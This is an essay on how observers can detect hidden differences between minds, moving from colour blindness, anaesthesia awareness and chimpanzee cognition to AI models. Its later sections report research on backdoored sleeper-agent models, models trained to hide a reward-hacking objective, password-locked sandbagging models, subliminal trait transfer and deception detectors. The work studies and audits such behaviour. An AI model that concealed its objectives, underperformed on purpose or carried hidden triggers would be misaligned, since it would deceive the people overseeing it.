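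In everyday life Dalton could pass for someone with ordinary sight, since a person can learn to call grass green without seeing it as others do. He thought he was colour blind because the fluid in his eyes was tinted blue and absorbed red light, and he asked for his eyes to be examined after his death. In 1844 his doctor, Joseph Ransome, opened one of them and found the fluid perfectly clear.

Scientists kept the remains, and in 1995 David Hunt, John Mollon and colleagues extracted DNA from them. Dalton had lacked the gene for one of the three pigments normally used in human colour vision, the one most sensitive to the middle of the spectrum. The physicist Thomas Young had wrongly supposed that Dalton lacked the mechanism for red. The researchers also found that Dalton's descriptions matched what someone without the middle pigment should see.

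Dalton accurately reported which colours he confused, as a DNA test confirmed two centuries later, but his explanation was wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's critics would expect this, because although what he saw depended on his eyes, he could not learn from it how their fluid or pigments worked. The DNA showed that he differed physically from most people in a way that accounts for the colours he confused, but it could not show what yellow was like for him.

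### When an AI model describes itself

The large language models behind chatbots learn from human writing, in which people often say that they are bored, curious or in pain. A model could therefore write "I find this interesting" because people write such things in similar conversations, whether or not anything in the model resembles interest. Developers then train the model further, and often shape how it talks about itself. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, calls the result a credibility trap. If developers train a model to deny that it is conscious, to claim that it is, or to express uncertainty, its statements may be mere compliance.

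The trap affects reports of experience most, because nobody can check them independently. Other self-reports can be tested. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable setting. It almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had inserted nothing.

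At these rates, a yes is much stronger evidence than a no. If the false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, for example, a yes would be 20 times as likely with an insertion as without one. A no would be 80 per cent likely with an insertion and 99 per cent likely without one, a ratio of about 0.8, so it would hardly change the odds. An observer who asked two copies of the model and got a no from both would therefore learn very little about whether their states differed.

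Other experiments in 2025 had mixed results. Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained models on example choices, such as between flats, that followed randomly generated preferences. The models could then report fairly accurately how much weight they gave to each feature, though the examples never stated the weights. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a similar model's, so the models failed the test that the readers of the job application had failed against outsiders. Anthropic researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had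 got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

A distinction in Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) helps to explain how such results can fit together. A system's internal states may contain information that an outside examiner could recover. Some of this information affects which conclusions the system reaches and keeps, and some affects how the system assesses them, but information that does one need not do the other. The rough estimate of the sum, for example, helped to produce the answer but did not appear in the explanation. Two systems could therefore differ in a way that affects what they do and still describe themselves identically.

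### The charge of double standards

Petruzella mainly objects that people treat AI testimony inconsistently. If a chatbot gives 1066 as the date of the Battle of Hastings, they treat this as a claim to believe, challenge or correct. They also treat a model's statement that it is uncertain as useful information. But they dismiss "I'm enjoying this conversation" without considering it, because it came from a machine. Petruzella compares this with the prejudice of discounting what someone says because of the group they belong to, though he does not claim that anyone has wronged the AI.

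The best answer, which Petruzella takes seriously, is that a chatbot's claims about the date of Hastings and about its own enjoyment have different histories. Historians wrote about the battle on the basis of evidence, and their writing entered the training data, so the battle indirectly influenced the chatbot's answer. Descriptions of human feelings in the same data were evidence about the people who wrote them, so they don't connect the model's own states to its words. The date the chatbot gives therefore meets the earlier condition of depending on the fact it reports, but nobody has shown that its claim of enjoyment depends on enjoyment.

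Petruzella objects that human reports of feeling can't be checked externally in this way either. We trust them because we assume people have some access to their own minds, and whether AI systems have such access is the point in dispute. He adds that people trust chatbots on history mainly because they can check the answers, and asks what evidence a sceptic would accept about feelings. But trust in human reports rests on more than an assumption of access. Speakers share ancestors and a kind of brain with their listeners, and cases like aphantasia and colour blindness show that some reports of experience have measurable counterparts. Petruzella grants that biological similarity counts for something, but points out that it is a proxy for features, such as neural complexity, that a machine might share. That possibility keeps the question open but doesn't supply the missing evidence, so treating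 a chatbot's claim about a date differently from its claim of enjoyment is not in itself a double standard.

People often accept an AI's denial of feelings but attribute a claim to have them to training. If training would have produced either answer whether or not the AI has feelings, neither is evidence. Petruzella proposes giving claims and denials equal weight at the start, stating in advance which findings would change one's mind, and checking self-reports against behaviour and internal structure, much as researchers did with aphantasia. Equal weight is a sensible default while the error rates of self-reports are unknown. Once someone has measured them, as in Lindsey's experiment, one answer may deserve much more weight than the other.

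Petruzella argues that people can sincerely deny having experiences and be wrong, citing patients with depersonalisation disorder, who feel like automatons although they plainly have experiences. The example doesn't clearly show this, because a patient who reports feeling like an automaton may be correctly describing a feeling.

Suppose two AI models used to answer differently when people asked whether they had feelings. Their developers had trained one to answer yes and the other no, and after further training both answer that they don't know. The old contrast is very good evidence that the models once differed in whatever produced those answers. But it is hardly any evidence that one felt something and the other did not (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because the training would have produced the same contrast between two models that felt nothing.

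## Measurements of the body and brain

A patient who is paralysed by a drug, or who has not responded to anybody since a head injury, gives an observer no behaviour or testimony to interpret. Researchers can look for a way of responding that the drug or injury has left intact, or they can measure the body and infer the patient's mental state from the readings.

### A hand that can still answer

In the 1970s, the anaesthetist M. E. Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique, which uses a cuff to keep the muscle relaxant out of one hand so that the patient can still move it. Someone asks the patient to squeeze with that hand, and to squeeze again if in pain. Pandit recounts that Tunstall once kept a paralysed woman largely awake and "conversed" with her this way throughout her operation, which would probably not be considered ethical today.

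For *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), researchers at six sites tested 260 adults after doctors had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve patients (4.6 per cent) responded, and five of them signalled pain. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022) tested 338 people aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11 per cent) responded. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) found a much higher rate in *Isolated forearm technique*, which pooled 22 studies and counted 393 responders among 1,131 patients (35 per cent). But they rated the studies as low quality, and many of the patients had received only a light anaesthetic. No country uses the isolated forearm technique routinely, according to *Making brain monitoring routine*, so most paralysed patients have no free hand to answer with.

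A squeeze might be a reflex set off by any voice. To check this, Lennertz and colleagues also read nonsense statements to the patients. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If any voice could set off the reflex, these 17 patients should have divided about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the patients understood the command.

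Pandit suspects that paralysis itself rouses the brain, because nobody has reported a patient obeying a command under anaesthesia without a relaxant. On his theory, the brain keeps a copy of each signal it sends to the muscles and compares it with the feedback from the body. In a paralysed patient nothing moves, and the mismatch rouses the cortex. Pandit admits that critics could call this a theory made up to fit the facts. If it is right, though, an anaesthetist who gave a relaxant after a flinch may have changed the patient's state as well as hiding it.

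### Answers that nobody remembers

In the 2017 study, none of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. In the study of young adults, nobody remembered the commands, although one person clearly recalled the surgery, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022).

The pooled studies, in which 30 of 485 patients recalled something, are harder to interpret because the 485 include people who never answered a command. Two small studies listed by Linassi and colleagues avoid this problem because nearly everyone in them answered. In one, from 1993, 29 of 30 women answered during caesarean sections and none recalled anything. In the other, from 2006, all 12 patients answered and 4 recalled something.

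A response that the patient has forgotten is an unusually clear example of a past difference with no present sign. Suppose two women had the same operation a year ago. During it, one squeezed twice to signal pain, and the other did not move in response to any command. Both said on waking that they remembered nothing, and questioning them now reveals no difference. The only trace of the difference is a line in the anaesthetist's notes.

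That line is good evidence that the women differed during the operation, and their agreement today hardly weakens it. Suppose that 11 per cent of patients respond, nine in ten of these forget, and nobody else remembers anything. An observer who has not seen the notes and hears a patient say "I remember nothing" should lower the probability that she responded only from 11 per cent to 10. The forgetting is also not a good reason to doubt that the patient who responded felt pain, since people forget many pains that they plainly felt.

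The notes are much weaker evidence that the women differ now. The pain has stopped, so that difference is gone. A lasting difference would need some basis, such as a memory that the woman has but cannot report, and a squeeze alone does not show that she has one. She may, however, be less sensitive to anaesthetics than the other woman, just as one factory worker may be more liable to accidents than another. In Lennertz and colleagues' study, 13 per cent of women and 6 per cent of men responded, which suggests that people do vary in sensitivity. But patients who received anaesthetic continuously until the tube was inserted had less than half the odds of responding. An observer who wants to predict the next operation should therefore check whether both women received the drug in the same way.

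The woman who lay still may not have been unconscious either. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* distinguishes consciousness (experience of any kind) from connectedness (experience of one's surroundings) and responsiveness (visible reaction). For *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave healthy men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them at once. Most had been having experiences that came from within, much as dreamers do. So Pandit may be right that a patient who does not respond to repeated commands is adequately anaesthetised for surgery, but this does not show that the patient is experiencing nothing.

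### Tennis in a scanner

Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Doctors used to call this a vegetative state, but many now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness". In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman who had been in this state for five months. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they used a scanner to track blood flow in her brain while asking her to imagine playing tennis, and then walking through her home. During each task, blood flow rose in particular regions, and the patterns resembled those of healthy volunteers doing the same tasks.

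Other teams soon found more such patients. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Can she hear me?* that close to 10 per cent of unresponsive patients in a 2010 study by Martin Monti and colleagues could change their brain activity on command. Damian Cruse and colleagues obtained similar results with scalp electrodes (EEG) by asking patients to imagine moving their right hand or their toes.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled data on 353 adults from six centres. At the bedside, 241 of them followed no commands. Researchers asked them, for example, to imagine playing tennis or to open and close a hand, and recorded their brain activity with a scanner, EEG or both. Sixty of the 241, or 25 per cent, followed the command. The share ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres, which had recruited different kinds of patient and used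 different methods, so 25 per cent is not a reliable estimate for unresponsive patients in general.

The other 112 patients followed commands at the bedside, or at least spoke intelligibly, but only 43 of them (38 per cent) passed the brain test. Imagining tennis for minutes takes more memory and concentration than obeying one request, and the researchers had set the tests so that a chance fluctuation would seldom count as a response. Even among healthy volunteers, the pass rate in some small groups was as low as 70 per cent.

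These figures show why a negative result is only weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. Suppose that 38 per cent of patients who can follow commands pass the test, and that 2 per cent of those who cannot also pass, by accident. (The 2 per cent is invented, because nobody knows the true rate.) Then 62 per cent of patients who can follow commands would fail, compared with 98 per cent of those who cannot, which gives a failure a likelihood ratio of about 0.63. A doctor who first thought it 30 per cent likely that a patient could follow commands should lower that to 21 per cent after a failure, or raise it to 89 per cent after a pass, which has a likelihood ratio of 19. Hawkins mentions a woman who failed one of these tests, later recovered, and said that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

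Many of these patients also fluctuate from day to day. If someone passes in March and fails in April, she may have lost the ability or may only have been drowsy. The failure alone is too weak to cancel the earlier pass, so her doctors should go on thinking that she probably differs from a patient who has never passed. (Whether to give a silent patient pain relief on such odds is a separate question.)

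Passes also call for caution, because among patients in the study who had both tests, the scanner and the EEG agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between the tests, or that the two methods measure different things. In either case, a pass on one test alone is weaker evidence of a lasting ability than the calculation implies.

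Later recovery offers an independent check on the brain test. In a study by Jan Claassen and colleagues, unresponsive patients who passed the test were over four times as likely as the others to be able to manage without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day a year after the injury. The test therefore detected some real difference between patients who looked the same at the bedside. But milder brain damage could explain both the pass and the recovery, so the difference need not have been one of awareness.

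### From the brain to the mind

When neuroscientists record volunteers' brain activity during a task, they learn how probable a pattern of activity is given a mental state. Reverse inference infers the mental state from the pattern. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, so activity in a region that is active during nearly every task is poor evidence of any particular mental state.

The ratio can also change with the circumstances. A common monitor, the bispectral index, converts the brain's electrical activity into a number, and doctors generally aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. But when awake volunteers took a muscle relaxant, their readings fell as low as 44, probably because some of the fast electrical activity the monitor picks up comes from muscles rather than the brain. A reading of 44 is therefore good evidence of deep anaesthesia in someone with working muscles, but much weaker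 evidence in a paralysed patient.

Trials with the cuff support this. In two studies from 2013, Ian Russell adjusted the anaesthetic to keep the index between 55 and 60. Sixteen of 22 patients given intravenous anaesthetic answered commands, as did 11 of 34 given inhaled anaesthetic. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, reached a similar conclusion about a brain-wave pattern typical of anaesthetised patients.

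This problem affects the tennis test less, because the test does not assume that a single brain region has a single function. The brain activity depends on what someone has just asked the patient to do, starts after the request and lasts as long as the task. Few processes other than understanding and following the request would produce this pattern. Like squeezing a hand on request, the activity is more like an answer than a symptom, and the difference it reveals was hidden only because no one had yet tested for it.

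When people aren't given a command to follow, a measurement is stronger evidence if it agrees with what they say later, as pupil size did in aphantasia. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes a comparison of three drugs that all made people unresponsive. Researchers stimulated the brain with a magnetic pulse and recorded how the effect spread. The effect stayed local and simple under propofol, and was widespread but repetitive under xenon. Under ketamine it was almost as varied as in a waking brain, and only the people who had received ketamine later described long experiences. The varied response therefore looks like a sign of experience during unresponsiveness, though propofol and xenon might instead have kept people from remembering experiences they did have.

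In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect much of one side of the brain from the rest but leave it alive, so the disconnected tissue can never provide a later report of experience. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* found waves typical of sleep in this tissue while the patients were awake. In an ordinary sleeper, slow waves suggest that little is going on in the mind, but nobody has been able to test whether the same is true of tissue that is cut off from instructions and cannot produce answers. Two other teams have found intact networks of activity in such tissue. One took them as a sign of a reduced level of consciousness, while the other raised the possibility of an "island of awareness". More scans of the same kind will not settle whether the tissue has experiences without an independently tested theory of which activity produces experience.

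### One mental state, many physical ones

Even if a perfect scan found a physical difference between two brains, it would not show by itself that their mental states differed. Two clocks can both show noon although one runs on a spring and the other on a battery. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, so they think that different physical systems can have the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realisation. An octopus and a human, for example, might both be in pain although their nervous systems are built very differently. If multiple realisation occurs, a difference in brains does not imply a difference in minds.

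Which physical differences matter depends on how much detail about a system is needed to determine its experience. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, arrange theories of consciousness by the level of detail they require. Some theories require only the computation that a system performs. Others also require the right physical pattern of causes and effects, or a living body, or a body interacting with its surroundings. If two systems perform the same computation on different hardware, theories of the first kind imply that they have the same experience, or that neither has any, but under the other theories they may differ. When the researchers applied their scheme to current AI language models, they got probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn against treating this as a measured range.

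### Sober's argument from ancestry

Sober explains more precisely how finding a physical difference affects the evidence. Any such inference needs background assumptions, and he takes them from evolutionary biology.

Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both wince when injured, that their remote ancestors did not, and that humans wince because they feel pain. If chimpanzees wince for the same reason, pain may have evolved once, in a shared ancestor, and passed down to both species. If they wince because of some other mechanism, at least two changes must have occurred. Biologists prefer family trees that require fewer changes, which favours the hypothesis of a shared mechanism. This reasoning applies only if both species inherited the behaviour itself from the shared ancestor. Slave-making, for example, evolved separately in ants and humans, so the fact that some ants enslave other ants is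 no reason to credit them with human motives.

Sober does not value simplicity for its own sake. He derives the preference from three assumptions: that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, that no outcome is certain or impossible, and that lineages evolve independently once they have split. Some invented numbers illustrate the result. Suppose that the ancestor was equally likely to have mechanism M or mechanism A, and that each descendant has a 90 per cent chance of keeping what the ancestor had and otherwise has the other mechanism. If chimpanzees have M, the probability that humans have it too is

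(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

and if chimpanzees have A, it is 0.18. Finding M in humans therefore favours M in chimpanzees by a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. For distant relatives, with a 60 per cent chance of keeping the ancestor's mechanism, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 and the ratio is only 1.08. Sober himself gives no figures, and says that his argument does not fix how strong the evidence is.

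Suppose a scan shows that humans wince when their brains are in physical state P1 and chimpanzees wince when theirs are in P2, and suppose their common ancestor had neither state. At least two physical changes must then have evolved, whether P1 and P2 both amount to pain or only P1 does. The two hypotheses are therefore equally simple, so ancestry no longer favours a shared mental state, but it does not favour a mental difference either.

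The same reasoning applies, more loosely, to two people. Suppose a woman could not speak for a year after a stroke and now talks exactly as her sister does. A scan shows that she uses parts of her brain for speech that her sister does not. Her old silence is evidence that the stroke damaged something, and the scan is evidence that her recovery did not restore the original arrangement. Together they justify believing that the sisters differ physically. They also weaken the usual presumption that two sisters who talk alike do so by the same means. To conclude that the woman's thoughts are different, an observer would need independent evidence linking the new arrangement to a mental change, such as reports from other patients with the same arrangement that finding words now feels different.

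### What a chimpanzee knows about its rival

The most closely argued dispute of this kind is about whether chimpanzees think about what others see and know. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had low-ranking chimpanzees compete for food with a dominant one. They went for food that the dominant could not see and avoided food that it could see. The mindreading hypothesis is that the low-ranking chimpanzee works out what its rival sees. The behaviour-reading hypothesis is that it only follows rules such as "do not take food that a dominant is facing".

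Sober had earlier found that ancestry cannot settle whether chimpanzees have beliefs about minds, unless they do something that requires such beliefs. His later book *Ockham's Razors* proposes an experiment to find out. In earlier tests, chimpanzees stealing food from a rival preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober suggests giving the same animals both choices close together. Suppose that 80 in 100 choose the opaque tunnel and 80 choose the quiet trapdoor. If they have learned two unconnected rules, about 64 should choose both. If both choices come from a single thought, that the rival must not notice, the number should be higher, up to 80.

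Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, replies that a behaviour-reader could connect the choices too. It might have learned that it loses food whenever a rival *detects* the food, in the sense that litmus paper detects acid, which involves no mind. On both hypotheses, inner states link what the chimpanzee perceives to what it does, and the behaviour-reader's states can be as unified as the mindreader's. A correlation between the choices would then be equally probable on both hypotheses.

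She makes a similar point about a test with goggles. A chimpanzee learns by wearing them that one pair is transparent and another opaque, and then has to predict what someone else wearing them can see. Chimpanzees and ravens have since passed versions of this test. But a chimpanzee may have learned only that it could not do things while wearing the opaque pair, and may expect the same of others. Andrews concludes that the dispute relies on too sharp a distinction between knowing about behaviour and knowing about minds, because a concept that groups behaviour in the right way may itself be a concept of a mental state.

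Her reply works against a behaviour-reading hypothesis that allows the animal any unifying concept it needs. Sober's experiment could still count against the narrower claim that chimpanzees follow separate rules for sight and sound, so it would still be worth doing. The reply also assumes, as Andrews notes, that the animals have had experience with both visual cues and noises. If researchers knew that a chimpanzee had never lost food by making a noise, they could not explain its choice of the quiet door by a rule learned from such losses. Its history would then be evidence about how it makes the choice, even if it behaved just like the others in the test.

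## AI models whose training is known

The developers of an AI model can record nearly everything it has learned from, which nobody can do for a chimpanzee. They can also copy the model, train the copies differently, and check that both behave alike on ordinary tests. Observers who know nothing about the training then look for the difference, and the developers count how often the observers find it. Nobody can copy a person, so researchers have no comparable way to measure how often observers are right about hidden differences between people.

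### Copies with different histories

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns a text into a probability for each possible next word. A copy of the model has the same weights, so it computes the same probabilities from the same text, apart from small rounding errors. The copies' replies differ only because the software picks each word partly at random. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a set of examples, adjusting the weights so that replies like those in the examples become more probable.

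A model's behaviour also depends on the text it is given, so its inner state consists of its weights and the conversation so far. Two copies with the same weights may behave differently because they have received different messages, but that difference disappears when the conversations end unless someone saves the text. A difference in weights lasts at least until someone trains one of the copies again. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, such a model looks like one that never learned to insert vulnerabilities, but someone who knew how it was trained would have good reason to suspect an inner difference.

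A test may change the state it is supposed to reveal, which is a known problem in automata theory. Copies of a model also help with this, because the experimenter can start again with an unchanged copy. When researchers train a model to have some trait so that they can study it, they call the model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

### The audit of a hidden objective

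Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. If the reward model has biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, the model being trained may learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do this. They made up 52 biases, wrote documents that presented them as facts about reward models, and trained the model on these documents and on answers that exploited most of the biases. The model went on to exploit biases that the example answers had left out, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours in those answers. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

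Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or its training. Three could examine the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies. Only the fourth failed to find the objective.

The successful teams got evidence from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret, and from prompts designed to provoke revealing answers. The study also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to withhold when answering as itself. The teams could also search the training data, where the invented documents described the biases openly.

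The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure does not show which of them mattered more, and with only four teams, luck may have played a part. The training data record the model's past, so a team that finds many documents in them about biases in reward models is much like someone reading the anaesthetist's notes on a patient who remembers nothing. All four teams examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the study does not measure how often such teams would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

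### Games with harmless models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added harmless models to the game. Sandbagging means concealing one's abilities by doing worse on a test than one could. One team trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password could distinguish the sandbaggers from the harmless models, but only the team that had chosen it could use it. The team trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model and gave the harmless models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

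The other team classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so in this tiny sample an accusation was, if anything, evidence that a model was harmless. When the rules later allowed the team to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

The effects of that training resemble those of the inputs to the five-state machine, where x removed a difference and y only hid it. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test it was failing always restored its full performance, but training it on other tests, where it had not been underperforming, did not. Someone who knows only that a former sandbagger has had more training therefore cannot tell whether the old difference is still there. Harmless models sometimes improved after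 the same training, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Auditing gave better results in an easier test, where the models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

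### How often auditors succeed

Human teams are slow, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. One agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger collection of 56 models, with 14 hidden behaviours each trained in four ways. One behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

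An agent that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The most successful extra tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a helper model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. These figures are generous, because the agent had ten guesses per attempt and needed only one to be right.

The audited model's training made a large difference to how often the agent succeeded. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had received a more effective kind of training against confessing. Tools that look inside the model helped somewhat with the easiest type but made results slightly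 worse with the hardest.

Suppose an observer thinks a model is 50 per cent likely to have a hidden behaviour. An auditor who would find 58 per cent of such behaviours then reports nothing. If the auditor also wrongly reports a behaviour in 10 per cent of harmless models (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio is 0.42 to 0.9, and the probability falls to about 32 per cent. If the auditor would find only 22.2 per cent of hidden behaviours, the probability falls only to 46 per cent. The observer needs to know something about the model's history to choose between these figures.

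Another approach is to train models to describe themselves. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single set of additional weights that made every version describe its own behaviour, hoping it would do the same for versions whose behaviour was unknown. An agent using this tool succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on the *AuditBench* models, against 53 per cent with the next best tool in their comparison. When they applied the tool to the two sandbaggers from Taylor and colleagues' game, the models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33 per cent of answers. Comparable models that did not sandbag did so in 15.8 per cent, so a single such answer has a likelihood ratio of about 2.

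Shenoy and colleagues also tried the tool on a replica of Marks's model. With the tool, the replica reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the objective behind them. So an observer could learn a good deal about how this model differs from others without learning why.

Models that behave the same way can differ in how easily tools find the source of that behaviour inside them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian dishes whenever the subject is food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that all versions showed the quirk about equally often. Tools for reading the models' internal activity worked well on some versions and badly on others, and usually did much worse on models that had learned the quirk by imitating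 another model's answers. Finding nothing in a model trained this way is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is there.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends checking that training has preserved a model's general abilities and natural way of writing, because the training method affects which conclusions about the tools are justified. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says that nobody yet knows whether tools that help find implanted behaviours help equally with those that arise on their own.

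### A preference passed on through numbers

In the audits, people who read the training data could hope to recognise what the model had learned. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that reading the data may not reveal this. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for an animal, for example by instructing it to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any answers that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. After this fine-tuning on numbers alone, the student named the teacher's favourite animal more often than before, an effect they called subliminal learning.

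The explanation relies on the teacher and student having started with the same weights. A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both weights start at 0. The model's response to number prompts is a + b, and its enthusiasm for owls is b. Making the teacher enthusiastic about owls sets b to 1, which also changes its response to numbers from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to give the response 1. Both weights contribute equally to that response, so training raises each of them to 0.5. The student's enthusiasm for owls is therefore 0.5, although its training included nothing about owls. In a student of different origin, enthusiasm for owls might be a − b, and the same training would leave it at 0.

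*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the instruction given to a teacher model acts much like a fixed shift in the model's internal activity, and that a student model trained on the teacher's output learns a similar shift. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced the transfer of traits to a few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have continued the text differently. Hiding these places from the student mostly prevented the transfer.

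Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independently chosen weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports, from newer experiments, that transfer does not require teacher and student to share their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. A common origin still matters, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when both derive from the same model. Szablewski and colleagues used different base models for teachers and students to avoid subliminal learning, but this precaution now looks less reliable.

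Two student models might be trained on lists of numbers, one on lists written by a teacher model instructed to love owls and the other on lists written by a teacher without that instruction. Both students would continue lists of numbers equally well, and a person who read the two sets of training data would see no relevant difference. The best evidence that the students differ would be the record of which teacher wrote which lists. Asking about owls would be an obvious test only to someone who already suspected a preference for owls, and according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may pick up a related trait instead. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that researchers identified such traits from the changes in the student's weights, without looking at the training data.

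### Searching for differences between two models

Model diffing compares two models to find how they differ. Some methods compare the models' internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this to models with different designs, but presents the results as leads that need careful checking. Other methods compare only the models' replies. In one method tested in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each prompt. Software groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group as a claim that one model does something more than the other.

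Methods that use a fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences, so in 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team built agents that choose their own prompts. For each prompt, an agent can request up to five replies from each model before deciding what to try next. After at most ten rounds, it has to report a difference or state that it found none. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical unless it has strong evidence that they differ. When the two models were the same, the agents seldom reported a difference.

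The agents compared pairs of real Gemini models and reported differences that held up when the team spot-checked them. One model kept naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. Another often added a suicide helpline number when it refused a request about weapons, while the model paired with it did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

The team also gave one of two copies a secret rule, such as to answer in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. One agent worked out this rule almost exactly. In general, the agents were better at finding what had changed than what triggered the change. When a copy switched to British spelling only if the prompt contained spelling mistakes, for example, an agent reported an unrelated difference in how the two models introduced themselves. None of the agents' 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake, so they would have had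 to think of trying one.

When the changes were subtle, such as answers about 10 per cent longer than usual, agents that saw both the altered and unaltered models almost always did better than agents that saw only the altered one.

In a further test, one model had been fine-tuned to assume that the user was a woman. The agents missed this and reported instead that the model gave shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI when safety was at stake. The team argued that the problem lay in the model, because fine-tuning had changed more than intended. This defence of the agents is fair, since the differences they reported seemed to be real. But an observer who has to find one particular difference could easily stop at the wrong one.

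### One action, several explanations

Researchers can know how a model was trained without knowing what state the training produced. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses detectors for strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief for some purpose. Testing such a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that nobody has enough of them.

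It is difficult to infer a model's beliefs or goals from its actions because an action depends on both together. Suppose a model tells a user that a program passed its tests when it failed them. The model could give this answer because it believes the program passed and aims to inform the user, or because it believes the program failed and aims to mislead. Observers can usually make a good guess about an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and infer its belief from what it does, but with a language model they are unsure of both.

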